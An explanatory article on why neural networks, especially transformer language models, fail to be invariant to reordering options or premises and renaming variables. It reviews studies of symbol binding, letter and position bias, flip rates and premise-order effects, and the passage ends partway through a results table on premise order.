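# Invariances in language and reasoning tasks, and why neural networks fail to learn them

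## What does it mean for a language or reasoning task to have an invariance?

A task has an invariance when some change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, the sum of a column of numbers does not depend on their order. Many language and reasoning tasks also have invariances. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question does not change which one is right, and renaming the variables in a computer program does not change its output. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. Nothing guarantees that the resulting function has the task's invariances. Large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, can answer a question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another.

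### One question, 24 orderings

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks which city is the capital of France. The options are (A) Budapest, (B) Paris, (C) Heidelberg and (D) Zurich, so the right choice is B. An examiner could list the same four cities in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Changing the order doesn't add or remove any facts, so a person who knows the answer to one version knows the answer to all of them.

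A *rewriting* is a change to the input that leaves the meaning of the correct answer unchanged, such as swapping the first two cities. If x is the question as first printed and g is a rewriting, g·x is the question after the rewriting. The *orbit* of x is the set of all inputs that the rewritings can produce from x, here the 24 versions. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) state these ideas using group theory. Their rewritings form a group G, which means that G includes the rewriting that does nothing, that any two rewritings in succession amount to a single rewriting in G, and that every rewriting has an inverse in G that undoes it. One can therefore get from any version to any other, so the orbit is the same whether one starts from the version in a benchmark file or from another.

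*Invariance* is the property that the output of a function f stays the same under every rewriting of a given kind:

f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in G and every x.

The formula can describe a task or a network, and the two are easy to confuse. If f gives the correct answer to every input, the formula describes the task, and we can check it by thinking about the task. If f is a trained network, we can establish the formula only by proof or experiment.

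Letters need a different property. If the examiner swaps Budapest and Paris, the right city is still Paris but the right letter changes from B to A. *Equivariance* is the property that the output changes in step with the input:

f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x),

where ρ(g) is the reshuffling of letters that matches the reshuffling of cities. The chosen content must be invariant and the chosen letter equivariant. A model with an invariant letter would answer B to all 24 versions. Paris stands in second place in only six of them, so the model would score 25%, no better than a guess.

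Tahmasebi and Weber ran the comparison on 500 four-option questions from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions. They gave each question to the open model Qwen2.5-7B with its options in many orders, then took a vote over 16 of those orders. The vote was right on 94.6% of questions when they translated each letter back into the option it stood for before voting, and on 24.4% when they voted on the raw letters. To answer by letter, a model must know the answer and also link each option to its letter, which is called *symbol binding*.

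### The main kinds of rewriting

Most of the research is on six kinds of invariance. In the table, a premise is a statement that a problem takes as given, worked examples are solved cases that come before the new case in a prompt, and a graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them.

| Kind of rewriting | Input | After the rewriting | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | Capital of France? A Budapest, B Paris | Capital of France? A Paris, B Budapest | Paris; the letter moves from B to A |
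| Order of premises | Ana is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Cem. Who is tallest? | Ben is taller than Cem. Ana is taller than Ben. Who is tallest? | Ana |
| Order of worked examples | Great film: positive. Dull plot: negative. Lovely cast: ? | Dull plot: negative. Great film: positive. Lovely cast: ? | Positive |
| Names of variables | x = 3; y = x + 1; print(y) | a = 3; b = a + 1; print(b) | 4 |
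| Labels of graph nodes | Edges 1–2 and 2–3. How many edges touch node 2? | Edges 3–1 and 1–2. How many edges touch node 1? | 2 |
| Paraphrase | The lawyer saved the author. Who did the saving? | The author was saved by the lawyer. Who did the saving? | The lawyer |

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) adds to the list the order of facts in a long context and the order of candidate solutions that a model has to judge. Whether the answer should stay the same depends on the question as well as the kind of rewriting. Relabelling the nodes of a graph doesn't change the number of edges, but if the question is which node has the most edges, the answer has to use that node's new label.

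A researcher can test the whole orbit for four options, but ten premises have 10! = 3,628,800 orders. A graph with 20 nodes has 20! relabellings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a machine that checked a million of them per second would need some 77,000 years. (The orbit can be somewhat smaller, because some relabellings of a symmetrical graph give the same description.) When a task allows several kinds of rewriting, the numbers of versions multiply. Tahmasebi and Weber use a puzzle about the heights of 11 people, with ten comparisons that can appear in any order and can each read "taller than" or "shorter than". The puzzle therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, versions. Training data and tests can include only a small fraction of such an orbit.

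Paraphrase is less exact than the other invariances in the table. Swapping "taller" for "shorter" along with the names preserves the meaning exactly, but free rewording has no fixed list of operations and may change the meaning. When Tahmasebi and Weber had a language model reword descriptions of graphs, 88% of the rewordings still described the same graph at 12 nodes, but only 67% did at 24. A model that changes its answer on the remaining third is not making an error. Results on paraphrase therefore depend on how carefully the researchers checked their paraphrases, which is hardly a concern when they shuffle a list of options.

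### Where order and names carry meaning

In other cases, the same operations change the answer. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, contrast "the tiger punched the panther" with "the panther punched the tiger", which uses the same words to describe the opposite event. In "the panther was punched by the tiger", the panther also comes first, but the tiger still throws the punch. Word order affects meaning through grammar, so no simple rule about position can determine who did what to whom.

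Networks are sometimes invariant to word order when they should not be. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) studied models that label a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The models largely kept their labels when the words of each sentence were randomly shuffled. For 98.7% of the examples in one standard dataset, the model RoBERTa gave the correct label for at least one of 100 shuffles, compared with an accuracy of 90.6% on normal sentences. With three labels and 100 attempts, even random guesses would nearly always include the right one, so the general insensitivity to shuffling is the stronger finding. This insensitivity does not extend to every task. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), full scrambling reduced the word-level accuracy of two multilingual masked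 models, which fill in missing words, to nearly zero in every language tested. Part of that drop occurred because the text was no longer well-formed. The difference between the studies probably also reflects the tasks, because vocabulary alone helps much more in choosing one of three labels than in predicting an exact missing word.

Multiple-choice options can also refer to one another. "All of the above" makes no sense as the first option, and "both a) and b)" changes meaning if different options are labeled a) and b). *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, contains 18 such questions. Its shuffling procedure does not reorder a question if an option mentions another by letter, and it shuffles only the earlier options if the last one is "all of the above" or "none of the above". With four options, the second kind of question has 3! = 6 valid orderings instead of 24.

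Invariance is harder to judge for events in time, because the order in which a text tells them is evidence, but not proof, of the order in which they happened. "She locked the door. She left the house" suggests that she locked the door before leaving, which the reverse order would not suggest. But stories sometimes tell a later event first. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, annotated 360 English narratives and found that 23.9% of the pairs in which one event precedes the other appear in reverse order. The order of telling is therefore useful to a reader, but one who always trusted it would be wrong on about one such pair in four.

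Renaming also has limits. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe a task in which the input is a sequence such as "a b … a" and the answer is whatever followed "a" last time, here "b". If "u" replaces "a" and "v" replaces "b" throughout, the same procedure gives "v". They point out that this works only if the relabelling respects the relations on which the task depends. Swapping "Paris" and "Zurich" in the question about France breaks the invariance, because the answer depends on a fact about Paris. Renaming variables can also fail if the new name is already in use. In "x = 3; y = 5; print(x)", renaming x to y changes the output from 3 to 5.

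A model must therefore learn which rewritings change the answer and which to ignore, and a test of invariance alone cannot show whether it has. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, cite the usual example from image recognition, a 6 that becomes a 9 when rotated, and then construct a task where every answer can be proved mathematically. Their networks must find the minimum spanning tree of a graph, which is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its nodes. An edge is left out of the tree exactly when it has the largest weight on some loop. Attaching extra nodes through a single edge creates no new loop through the original graph, so every original edge stays in or out of the tree as before. Attaching them through two edges does create such a loop, which can push an original edge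 out of the tree.

Dong and Qin trained a network in three ways to disregard single-edge attachments. On 16-node graphs, unwanted changes fell from 2.91% of test pairs to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with accuracy on unedited graphs essentially the same. These results count as a success by the usual measures, but the network also responded less often to two-edge attachments that did change the answer, down from 97.6% of pairs to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Some of the apparent invariance was therefore just insensitivity to attachments. The graphs are small and synthetic, which also makes the result clear, because nobody had to judge whether an edit preserved the answer.

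### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their design explains why these invariances do not come for free. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Budapest" may become "Buda" and "pest"). It gives each token an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training has set for that token. A *position encoding* supplies a second set of numbers for the token's place in the text. In the simplest version the two are added, so that the token in place i starts out as

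hᵢ = e(tokenᵢ) + pᵢ.

The next step is *attention*, which mixes information between tokens. The network multiplies each hᵢ by three matrices of weights to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then scores how relevant token j is to token i as sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key. It turns the scores for token i into positive shares aᵢⱼ that add up to one, and replaces hᵢ with the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ or, in most versions, adds this average to hᵢ. A model stacks many such layers, with other steps between them that process each token separately.

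In most language models, a *causal mask* restricts the average to j ≤ i, so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask is needed for *next-token training*, in which the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary at every position of a training text. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Without the mask, the network could copy that token from the input instead of predicting it. Alur and colleagues note that open models such as the Llama and Qwen series have this design, while the developers of GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and Grok have not published theirs.

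When Paris is second in the list, Budapest can affect the numbers the network computes for it, but Heidelberg and Zurich cannot. When Paris is last, all three can affect them, and its position encoding is different too. Order therefore affects the calculation through both the causal mask and the position encoding, and removing only one is not enough. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof that the causal mask alone lets a network reconstruct the order of its input. Removing both leaves a *bag-of-words* model, which has no information about order and so cannot distinguish who punched whom. The France question needs a network that ignores the order of the options but keeps the order of the words within each one. Names cause the same difficulty, because "x" and "a" have different embeddings, so a renamed program is a different set of numbers from the first layer on.

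Two versions of one question therefore go through different calculations, and the training loss, −log p, does not compare the results. The answers agree only if training happens to produce weights that make them agree.

### Wrong, inconsistent and spurious

A *spurious solution* is a rule that gives right answers on the training data by using features the task does not depend on, and that fails when those features change. For example, when GPT-4o generated the multiple-choice questions for LegalBench.PT, it put the correct answer second far too often, so the benchmark shuffles the options. A network trained on the unshuffled questions could do well by favouring B. In the narrative corpus of Sakhawat and colleagues, each pair of events stands in one of 13 possible relations. A rule that chooses "before" or "after" from the order in which the events are told is right on 60.1% of pairs, but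 fails on every flashback. According to *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), networks may arrive at solutions that ignore an invariance when spurious patterns are easier to learn.

Being wrong, being inconsistent across an orbit, and relying on a feature that merely correlates with the answer are different failures, though discussions of the subject often conflate them. Suppose a model answers the France question by always picking the longest option. It answers Heidelberg in all 24 orderings, so its proportion of plurality agreement (PPA, the share of orderings on which a model picks its own most frequent answer) is 100%, but it is wrong every time. On a test where the correct option tends to be the longest, the same rule would look both accurate and consistent, and reordering the options would not expose it. A model with a false fact in its weights might answer Zurich in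 all 24 orderings without relying on any spurious feature.

If a model's answer changes between versions of the question, at least one answer is wrong, since the right city is the same in every version. But the model may still be right on the version in the benchmark. Tahmasebi and Weber asked Qwen2.5-7B whether a given edge existed in graphs with 24 nodes. It was right 88% of the time on a single version of each graph, but that score does not measure its consistency. Across 16 versions, its answer changed at least once on 75% of the graphs.

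Real models also make consistent errors. On graphs of eight nodes that contain no closed loop, every model in that study tended to report one, however the nodes were numbered. For Qwen2.5-7B, combining answers across rewritings lowered accuracy on this task to 65%, from 76% for a single answer. Sakhawat and colleagues report something similar for logical consistency, a related property that requires a model to call B later than A if it calls A earlier than B. Violations ranged from 0.3% to 37.6% of event pairs across models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, but gave little indication of which answers were correct. Removing the contradictions with a solver barely changed accuracy on the relations the models had answered.

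A network can answer every version in a test correctly without using an invariant method. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) describes networks that, after training on transformed copies of the data, classify a whole orbit correctly but have learned a separate set of features for each transformation. That might be good enough for an orbit of 24, but a network cannot learn 20! relabellings one at a time.

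## Do models give the same answer when the options are reordered?

No language model tested so far gives the same answer to every question when the options are reordered, though the best models of 2026 come much closer than those of 2022. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest way to test this, because four options have only 24 orders. Sensitivity to order also matters when developers compare models by their scores on multiple-choice benchmarks, which usually list each question's options in a single order.

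### Cloze prompts and multiple-choice prompts

Early evaluations of large language models usually used *cloze prompting*. The researcher gives the model the question followed by one candidate answer, records the probability the model assigns to that answer, and repeats this for every candidate. The most probable candidate is taken as the model's choice. The order of the options cannot affect the result, because the model never sees two of them together.

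An option's probability depends on its wording as well as on whether it is correct. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) gives the example of a question about which line comes from *Macbeth*, where the right line could score badly just because its wording is unusual. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. To correct for such effects, researchers either took the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens or divided the answer's probability by the probability it would have after the bare prompt "Answer:". The choice of correction could change which option scored highest.

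The paper (ICLR 2023, often cited as "Robinson and Wingate") argues for *multiple-choice prompting* instead. The researcher gives the model the question and all the options, each labeled with a letter, and compares only the probabilities of the letters as the next token. This takes one run of the model, while cloze prompting takes one or two per option, and it lets the model compare the options with each other. However, the order of the options now matters, and the model must link each option to its letter, which is called symbol binding.

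GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, often lacked that link. In one example, it chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order. When pizza and French beans swapped places, it chose A again, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

### Measuring symbol binding

Robinson and colleagues measured binding with PPA, the share of orders in which a model picks its own most frequent answer. Suppose a model answers the question about the capital of France in all 24 orders and chooses Paris 14 times, Zurich six times, Heidelberg three times and Budapest once. Its PPA for the question is 14/24, or 58%. A dataset's PPA is the average over its questions.

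Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, so a model must give its most frequent answer in at least six of them, and PPA cannot fall below 25%. A model that always answers A gets this minimum, since each city is listed first in six of the orders. Random guessing would score about 36% on average, because 24 random choices rarely divide evenly among four options, but Robinson and colleagues treat 25% as the score for guessing.

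The test used 100 science questions from OpenBookQA and seven models with 1.5 billion to 178 billion weights. GPT-2, CodeParrot (GPT-2 with further training on code) and Curie, the smaller of two InstructGPT models, had a PPA close to 25%. That is below what guessing would give, so these models were probably choosing answers by their letter. GPT-3 scored higher, and the larger InstructGPT model and Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. Worked examples in the prompt raised every model's PPA.

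Size cannot be the only factor, because the largest model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, scored lower than GPT-3. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on code, and InstructGPT by training it further to follow instructions. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches binding because programs constantly use one symbol to stand for something else. But CodeParrot hardly improved on GPT-2, so code alone was not enough.

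They then compared the accuracy of the two kinds of prompt, each with five worked examples. For cloze prompting, the table gives the best result among the corrections.

| Test set | Prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT (larger) | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | Cloze | 57.4% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| | Multiple-choice | 41.4% | 77.4% | 83.0% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | Cloze | 76.4% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
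| | Multiple-choice | 70.8% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| RACE-m (reading) | Cloze | 57.2% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| | Multiple-choice | 50.2% | 89.6% | 89.2% |

On all three datasets, multiple-choice prompting hurt GPT-3 and helped the two models with high PPA. Robinson and colleagues then tested Codex on 20 datasets, with as many worked examples as would fit in the prompt. Multiple-choice prompting scored higher than cloze prompting on all but four, by 9.7 percentage points on average. The comparison favored cloze prompting, because they chose its best correction for each dataset after seeing the test results.

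These results fit the idea that binding makes multiple-choice prompts work, but they don't prove it. The comparison covers only three models, and the further training that gave Codex and InstructGPT a higher PPA may have improved many other abilities too. Both models also beat GPT-3 with cloze prompts, which have no letters to bind. PPA also mixes binding with knowledge. A model that links letters to options perfectly, but gives Paris and Zurich similar probabilities, may change its answer when the options are reordered and so get a low score.

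Part of the gain came from cloze prompting's sensitivity to formatting. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalization of letters in the options, the accuracy of Codex fell by 12.4 points with cloze prompts and by 1.3 with multiple-choice prompts. Adding extra spaces lowered accuracy by 10.3 and 0.5 points, respectively. The largest gain in the study, 44 points, was on a dataset with irregular spacing. An experiment to show that binding causes higher accuracy would have to change a model's binding without changing its knowledge.

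### Letters, positions and neighbours

A model that keeps answering A could be responding to the letter or to the first place in the list, and the two normally go together. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate them in 20 models. To show how large the effect can be, they first gave every correct answer the same letter in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D, compared with 53.1% on the original questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%).

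*Letter bias* is a preference for a letter wherever it appears, and *position bias* is a preference for a place in the list whatever its letter. Zheng and colleagues call the first "token bias". They grouped the questions by the letter of the right answer and calculated RStd, the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. RStd is zero if a model is equally accurate in every group.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with the letters shuffled (for example, B, D, A, C), and only 1.0 with no letters. If the model had favoured positions in the list, the unevenness that RStd measures should have remained without letters, so most of it came from the letters themselves.

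The results for other models were less clear. Without letters, a good deal of unevenness remained in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, and it slightly increased in two Llama 2 models on MMLU. Removing letters also changes the task in other ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option in full, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of the option texts, much as in cloze prompting. The experiment supports letter bias as a major cause but does not measure exactly how much each bias contributes.

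Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which letters LLaMA models of different sizes favored, even though the models shared training data. This suggests that letter bias does not come only from some letters being correct more often in the data. They suspect a more complicated interaction between data, model size and training settings.

Neither bias explains all the changed answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested models on questions with 20 options, of which only three were serious candidates. The models gave the other 17 almost no probability. Shuffling all 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the 17 unlikely options, while the three candidates kept their positions and letters, still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of answers, about as many as shuffling only the candidates.

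A preference for particular letters or positions cannot explain these changes, because the candidates kept the same letters and positions. The result is less surprising given that a transformer computes the numbers for each option partly from the options before it, including those the model rejects.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Several studies have examined how models choose an answer letter internally. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2025), Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the last token before the answer and found that attention in the middle layers plays an important part in predicting the letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt point out in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) that studying only the last token could miss a decision made earlier in the text, so they also examined the activations of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, at several earlier tokens.

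The researchers used two tasks. In one, which needs no outside knowledge, the prompt states that an object is white, asks what colour it is, and lists four colours. The other is a set of school science questions. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers for predicting something from the network's internal numbers at one token and one layer. Immediately after the last option, a probe could identify the option the model would choose. At the tokens "Answer: (", just before the model produces its letter, probes succeeded only in the later layers.

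Since the first option is normally A, a probe that identifies the chosen option might rely on either its place or its letter. Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random and kept the options in order. After the last option, the probe could still predict the chosen option's place but not its letter. Near the answer, it could predict the letter but not the place. This suggests that a model first selects an option by its content and then looks up the letter.

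A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To check whether the model used what the probe had found, Wong and colleagues used *patching*. They ran a model on two prompts with different correct letters, copied part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and measured how far the output moved towards the first answer. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change. The score was close to 0 when they copied the signal that the probe had found just after the last option, and above 1 when they copied the signal at the final token before the answer.

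Probes can therefore read the early signal, but it has little direct control over the answer and may be a by-product of the decision. But copying the complete internal state at the end of each option line, instead of only the signal from a probe, had a large effect in some conditions. When the researchers moved the option texts and matched the states by content, the scores were about 0.7 in both models. Something at those tokens does influence the answer, even if the probes did not isolate it. The evidence for two stages is fairly good for these two models and this prompt format, but larger models may work differently.

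If the account is right, reordering the options can change a model's answer in two ways. The model may select a different option, or it may select the same one but produce the wrong letter. Robinson and colleagues defined symbol binding by consistency across orders, which doesn't distinguish between these failures. Better binding would fix only the second, while using a network that ignores the order of the options, or averaging over many orders, would address both.

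### Flip rates in 2026

Better models are less sensitive to the order of options, but they are still not invariant to it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that GPT-4 was much less sensitive than InstructGPT, but still sensitive. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four smaller models on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge. They rotated the options so that each option of a four-option question appeared once at every letter, then calculated the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen option changed at least once.

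| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

A model that guessed at random would change its answer on 98% of four-option questions, so all four models do respond to content. But each changed its answer on at least a fifth of the MMLU questions.

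Larger models change their answers less often. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) used a set of tests called Facet-Probe in May 2026 to test 18 models that can process both images and text. The main comparison of option orders used two sets of text questions, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, with up to six orders per question. The flip rate was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7. Among the open models, it ranged from 27% for Qwen3.5-VL 27B to 79% for the version with 0.8 billion weights. The mean for all 18 models was 36%.

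The 13.4% reported for the best model in the paper's abstract is Gemini-Pro 3.1's average over five kinds of reordering, including reordering of documents and images. These flip rates also can't be compared directly with those of Hanna and Feng, because the questions are different, many in MMLU-Pro have more than four options, and testing more orders can raise the measured flip rate but never lower it.

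A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so some flips have nothing to do with order. To measure these, Paruchuri and colleagues sent the same questions to the two Gemini models six times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. After subtracting these flips, they attributed about 51–75% of the flip rate on MMLU-Pro to order. The excess over identical prompts averaged only about five percentage points across the option tests, and it shrank to about two when the output was more random.

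The researchers did not run this control on ChatGPT or Claude, but they asked all six commercial models the same questions three times in each order and took a majority vote. This changed the flip rates by no more than four points, so the published rates are not mainly noise. For the strongest models, though, the effect of order itself is probably smaller than the published rates.

Flips are most common when a model is unsure. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Ok, Park and Lee studied 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Flips occurred mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. This held even for questions that the model got wrong in every order, so higher error rates on hard questions don't fully explain the pattern. The pattern is consistent with option order tipping the choice between nearly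 tied options, but the study does not show that uncertainty causes the flips.

More reasoning reduces flips in some cases. When Hanna and Feng told GPT-4.1 mini to reason before answering, its flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.2 points and its accuracy rose by 7.3. The same instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6.5 points but left its flip rate almost unchanged, at 53.3%. In the Facet-Probe tests, the Gemini models' flip rates on MMLU-Pro stayed at 8–12% however many tokens they were given to reason, from about 1,000 to 24,000.

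Reordering the options also affects answers more than most other small changes to the prompt. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared four models on six datasets and found a mean consistency of 0.41 under reordering, 0.80 with new option labels, and 0.91 under paraphrase. Consistency under reordering was 0.33 on the three datasets that asked for opinions or values, where there is no correct answer to keep a model's choice stable, and 0.49 on the factual ones.

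### How stable accuracy can hide flips

Other studies from 2026 seem more reassuring. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, trained versions of Qwen3-14B to answer medical questions and found that one fixed shuffle of the options changed each version's average accuracy by less than a point. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, shuffling changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks, reports average accuracies between 51.7% and 57.0% over five random shuffles and takes this as confirmation that its rankings do not reflect position bias.

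These findings are consistent with the flip rates, because accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After a shuffle, it gets ten of those wrong, gets ten others right, and switches from one wrong option to another on five more. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its flip rate is 25%. New errors and new correct answers offset each other in accuracy, whereas the flip rate counts every changed answer.

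Ok and colleagues give exact limits for a test that rotates K options through all K positions. If F is the flip rate, A the average accuracy, and A₁ and A₂ the accuracies under any two of the rotations, then

|A₁ − A₂| ≤ F ≤ K(1 − A).

The first part holds because a question without a flip is either right in both rotations or wrong in both, so only flips can make the accuracies differ. A low flip rate therefore guarantees stable accuracy, but accuracy can also be stable when the flip rate is high. The second part holds because every question with a flip has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so the number of wrong answers limits the number of flips.

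A model that scores 90% on four-option questions in every rotation of the options can still change its answer on up to 4 × 10% = 40% of them, because the errors in each rotation can fall on different questions. For example, out of 100 questions, it might answer 60 correctly in every rotation and each of the other 40 wrongly in exactly one, with ten errors per rotation.

Random shuffling is also a poor test for letter bias. It spreads the correct answers roughly evenly over the letters, so a model that favours A gains when the right answer lands there and loses when it lands elsewhere. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when all the right answers were at A, 54.1% when they were at B, 50.1% at C and 41.2% at D. These scores average 53.4%, almost the same as its original score of 53.1%. Repeated random shuffles would each have given a score close to 53%, and a reader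 might have concluded that this very biased model was robust.

The conclusion in *AgentVQA* therefore doesn't follow from its evidence. Its scores are also averages over five models and six datasets, which gives opposite changes more chances to cancel. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* is more careful and does not treat its small differences as evidence of invariance. It set a threshold in advance, counting a change within two points either way as no change, and the whole margin of error fell inside that range in only nine of 18 comparisons.

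A bias score can mislead in a similar way. If a model chooses Paris in all four rotations, it picks each letter once, so only flips can make the letter totals uneven. Ok and colleagues use this fact to split the unevenness into two factors: the flip rate and how strongly the unstable answers favor particular letters. RStd splits in the same way when calculated over all the rotations. A model with many flips and a slight preference for some letters can therefore get the same score as one with few flips and a strong preference.

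This explains an odd result in Hanna and Feng. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but its flip rate hardly moved, from 54.7% to 53.3%. Dividing RStd by the flip rate shows that the lean among the unstable questions fell from about 10 points to 1.5. The model's answers still depended on the order for more than half of the questions, but its errors barely favoured any letter. By contrast, when GPT-4.1 mini wrote a free answer before seeing the options and then matched it to one of them, its flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.6 points, while its accuracy changed by only 0.3.

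*Worst-case accuracy* counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. In the example with 40 unstable questions, average accuracy is 90% and worst-case accuracy is 60%. Worst-case accuracy is more informative about reliability than average accuracy, but like the flip rate, it depends on how many orders the researchers try. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports both worst-case and average accuracy, and the ratio of the first to the second fell as the number of options grew.

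## Does the order of premises change what a model concludes?

Reordering the premises of a problem can change a model's conclusion, especially when the proof is long. Order invariance is harder to test with premises than with multiple-choice options, because a model only has to pick one option but has to combine the premises, and some orders make this easier than others. A wrong answer after a shuffle could therefore come from a failed invariance or from a harder problem.

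### Logical order and reading order

In logic, a conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. The order of the premises and how often each one appears make no difference, because "A and B" is true in exactly the same situations as "B and A" or "A and B and A". Shuffling and repeating premises are therefore both rewritings.

Order can still affect how much work it takes to reach the conclusion. Suppose a reader has one fact and three rules, and wants to know whether an alarm sounds. She reads the sentences once, in order, and applies a rule only when she already knows its condition holds.

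| Sentence | Proof order | What she must remember | Reversed order | What she must remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pump is on. | The pump is on | If the tank fills, the alarm sounds. | One rule |
| 2 | If the pump is on, the valve opens. | The valve opens | If the valve opens, the tank fills. | Two rules |
| 3 | If the valve opens, the tank fills. | The tank fills | If the pump is on, the valve opens. | Three rules |
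| 4 | If the tank fills, the alarm sounds. | The alarm sounds | The pump is on. | Three rules and a fact, with all three deductions still to make |

In proof order, she draws one conclusion from each rule and can then forget what came before. In reversed order, she can't conclude anything until the last sentence. She could do better by merging rules as she reads, since the first two combine into "if the valve opens, the alarm sounds". But when a long chain is in random order, neighbouring rules often don't connect, so she would have to remember several separate pieces.

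A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't forget sentences in this way. But the causal mask prevents a token from using anything that comes after it. In proof order, the fact that the valve opens comes before the rule "if the valve opens, the tank fills", so the model's representation of the rule can reflect that fact. In reversed order, the rule comes first, and later tokens have to combine the two. A model that writes out its proof can look back at the premises at each step, but it has to find the rule it needs, which in proof order is always the next one in the text.

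### Proofs with up to 12 rules

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured this effect with rules made of invented words, such as "If kere and riff, then tess". Each problem listed rules, then facts about a person called Alice, and then a conclusion to prove. The conclusion always followed from these rules and facts, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid.

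Each proof needed between 4 and 12 rules, and the researchers added 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant ones. They put the relevant rules in five different orders and measured each order by its Kendall tau (τ), which reflects how many pairs of rules are in the same relative order as in the proof. A τ of 1 is proof order, −1 is the reverse, and 0 means no overall relation to proof order. They wrote 200 problems for each of the nine proof lengths and made 15 versions of each problem, for a total of 27,000 prompts.

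They tested four models that are now several generations old. These are the shares of correct proofs for problems with 12 rules and no distracting rules:

| Model | Proof order (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Reversed (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
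| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

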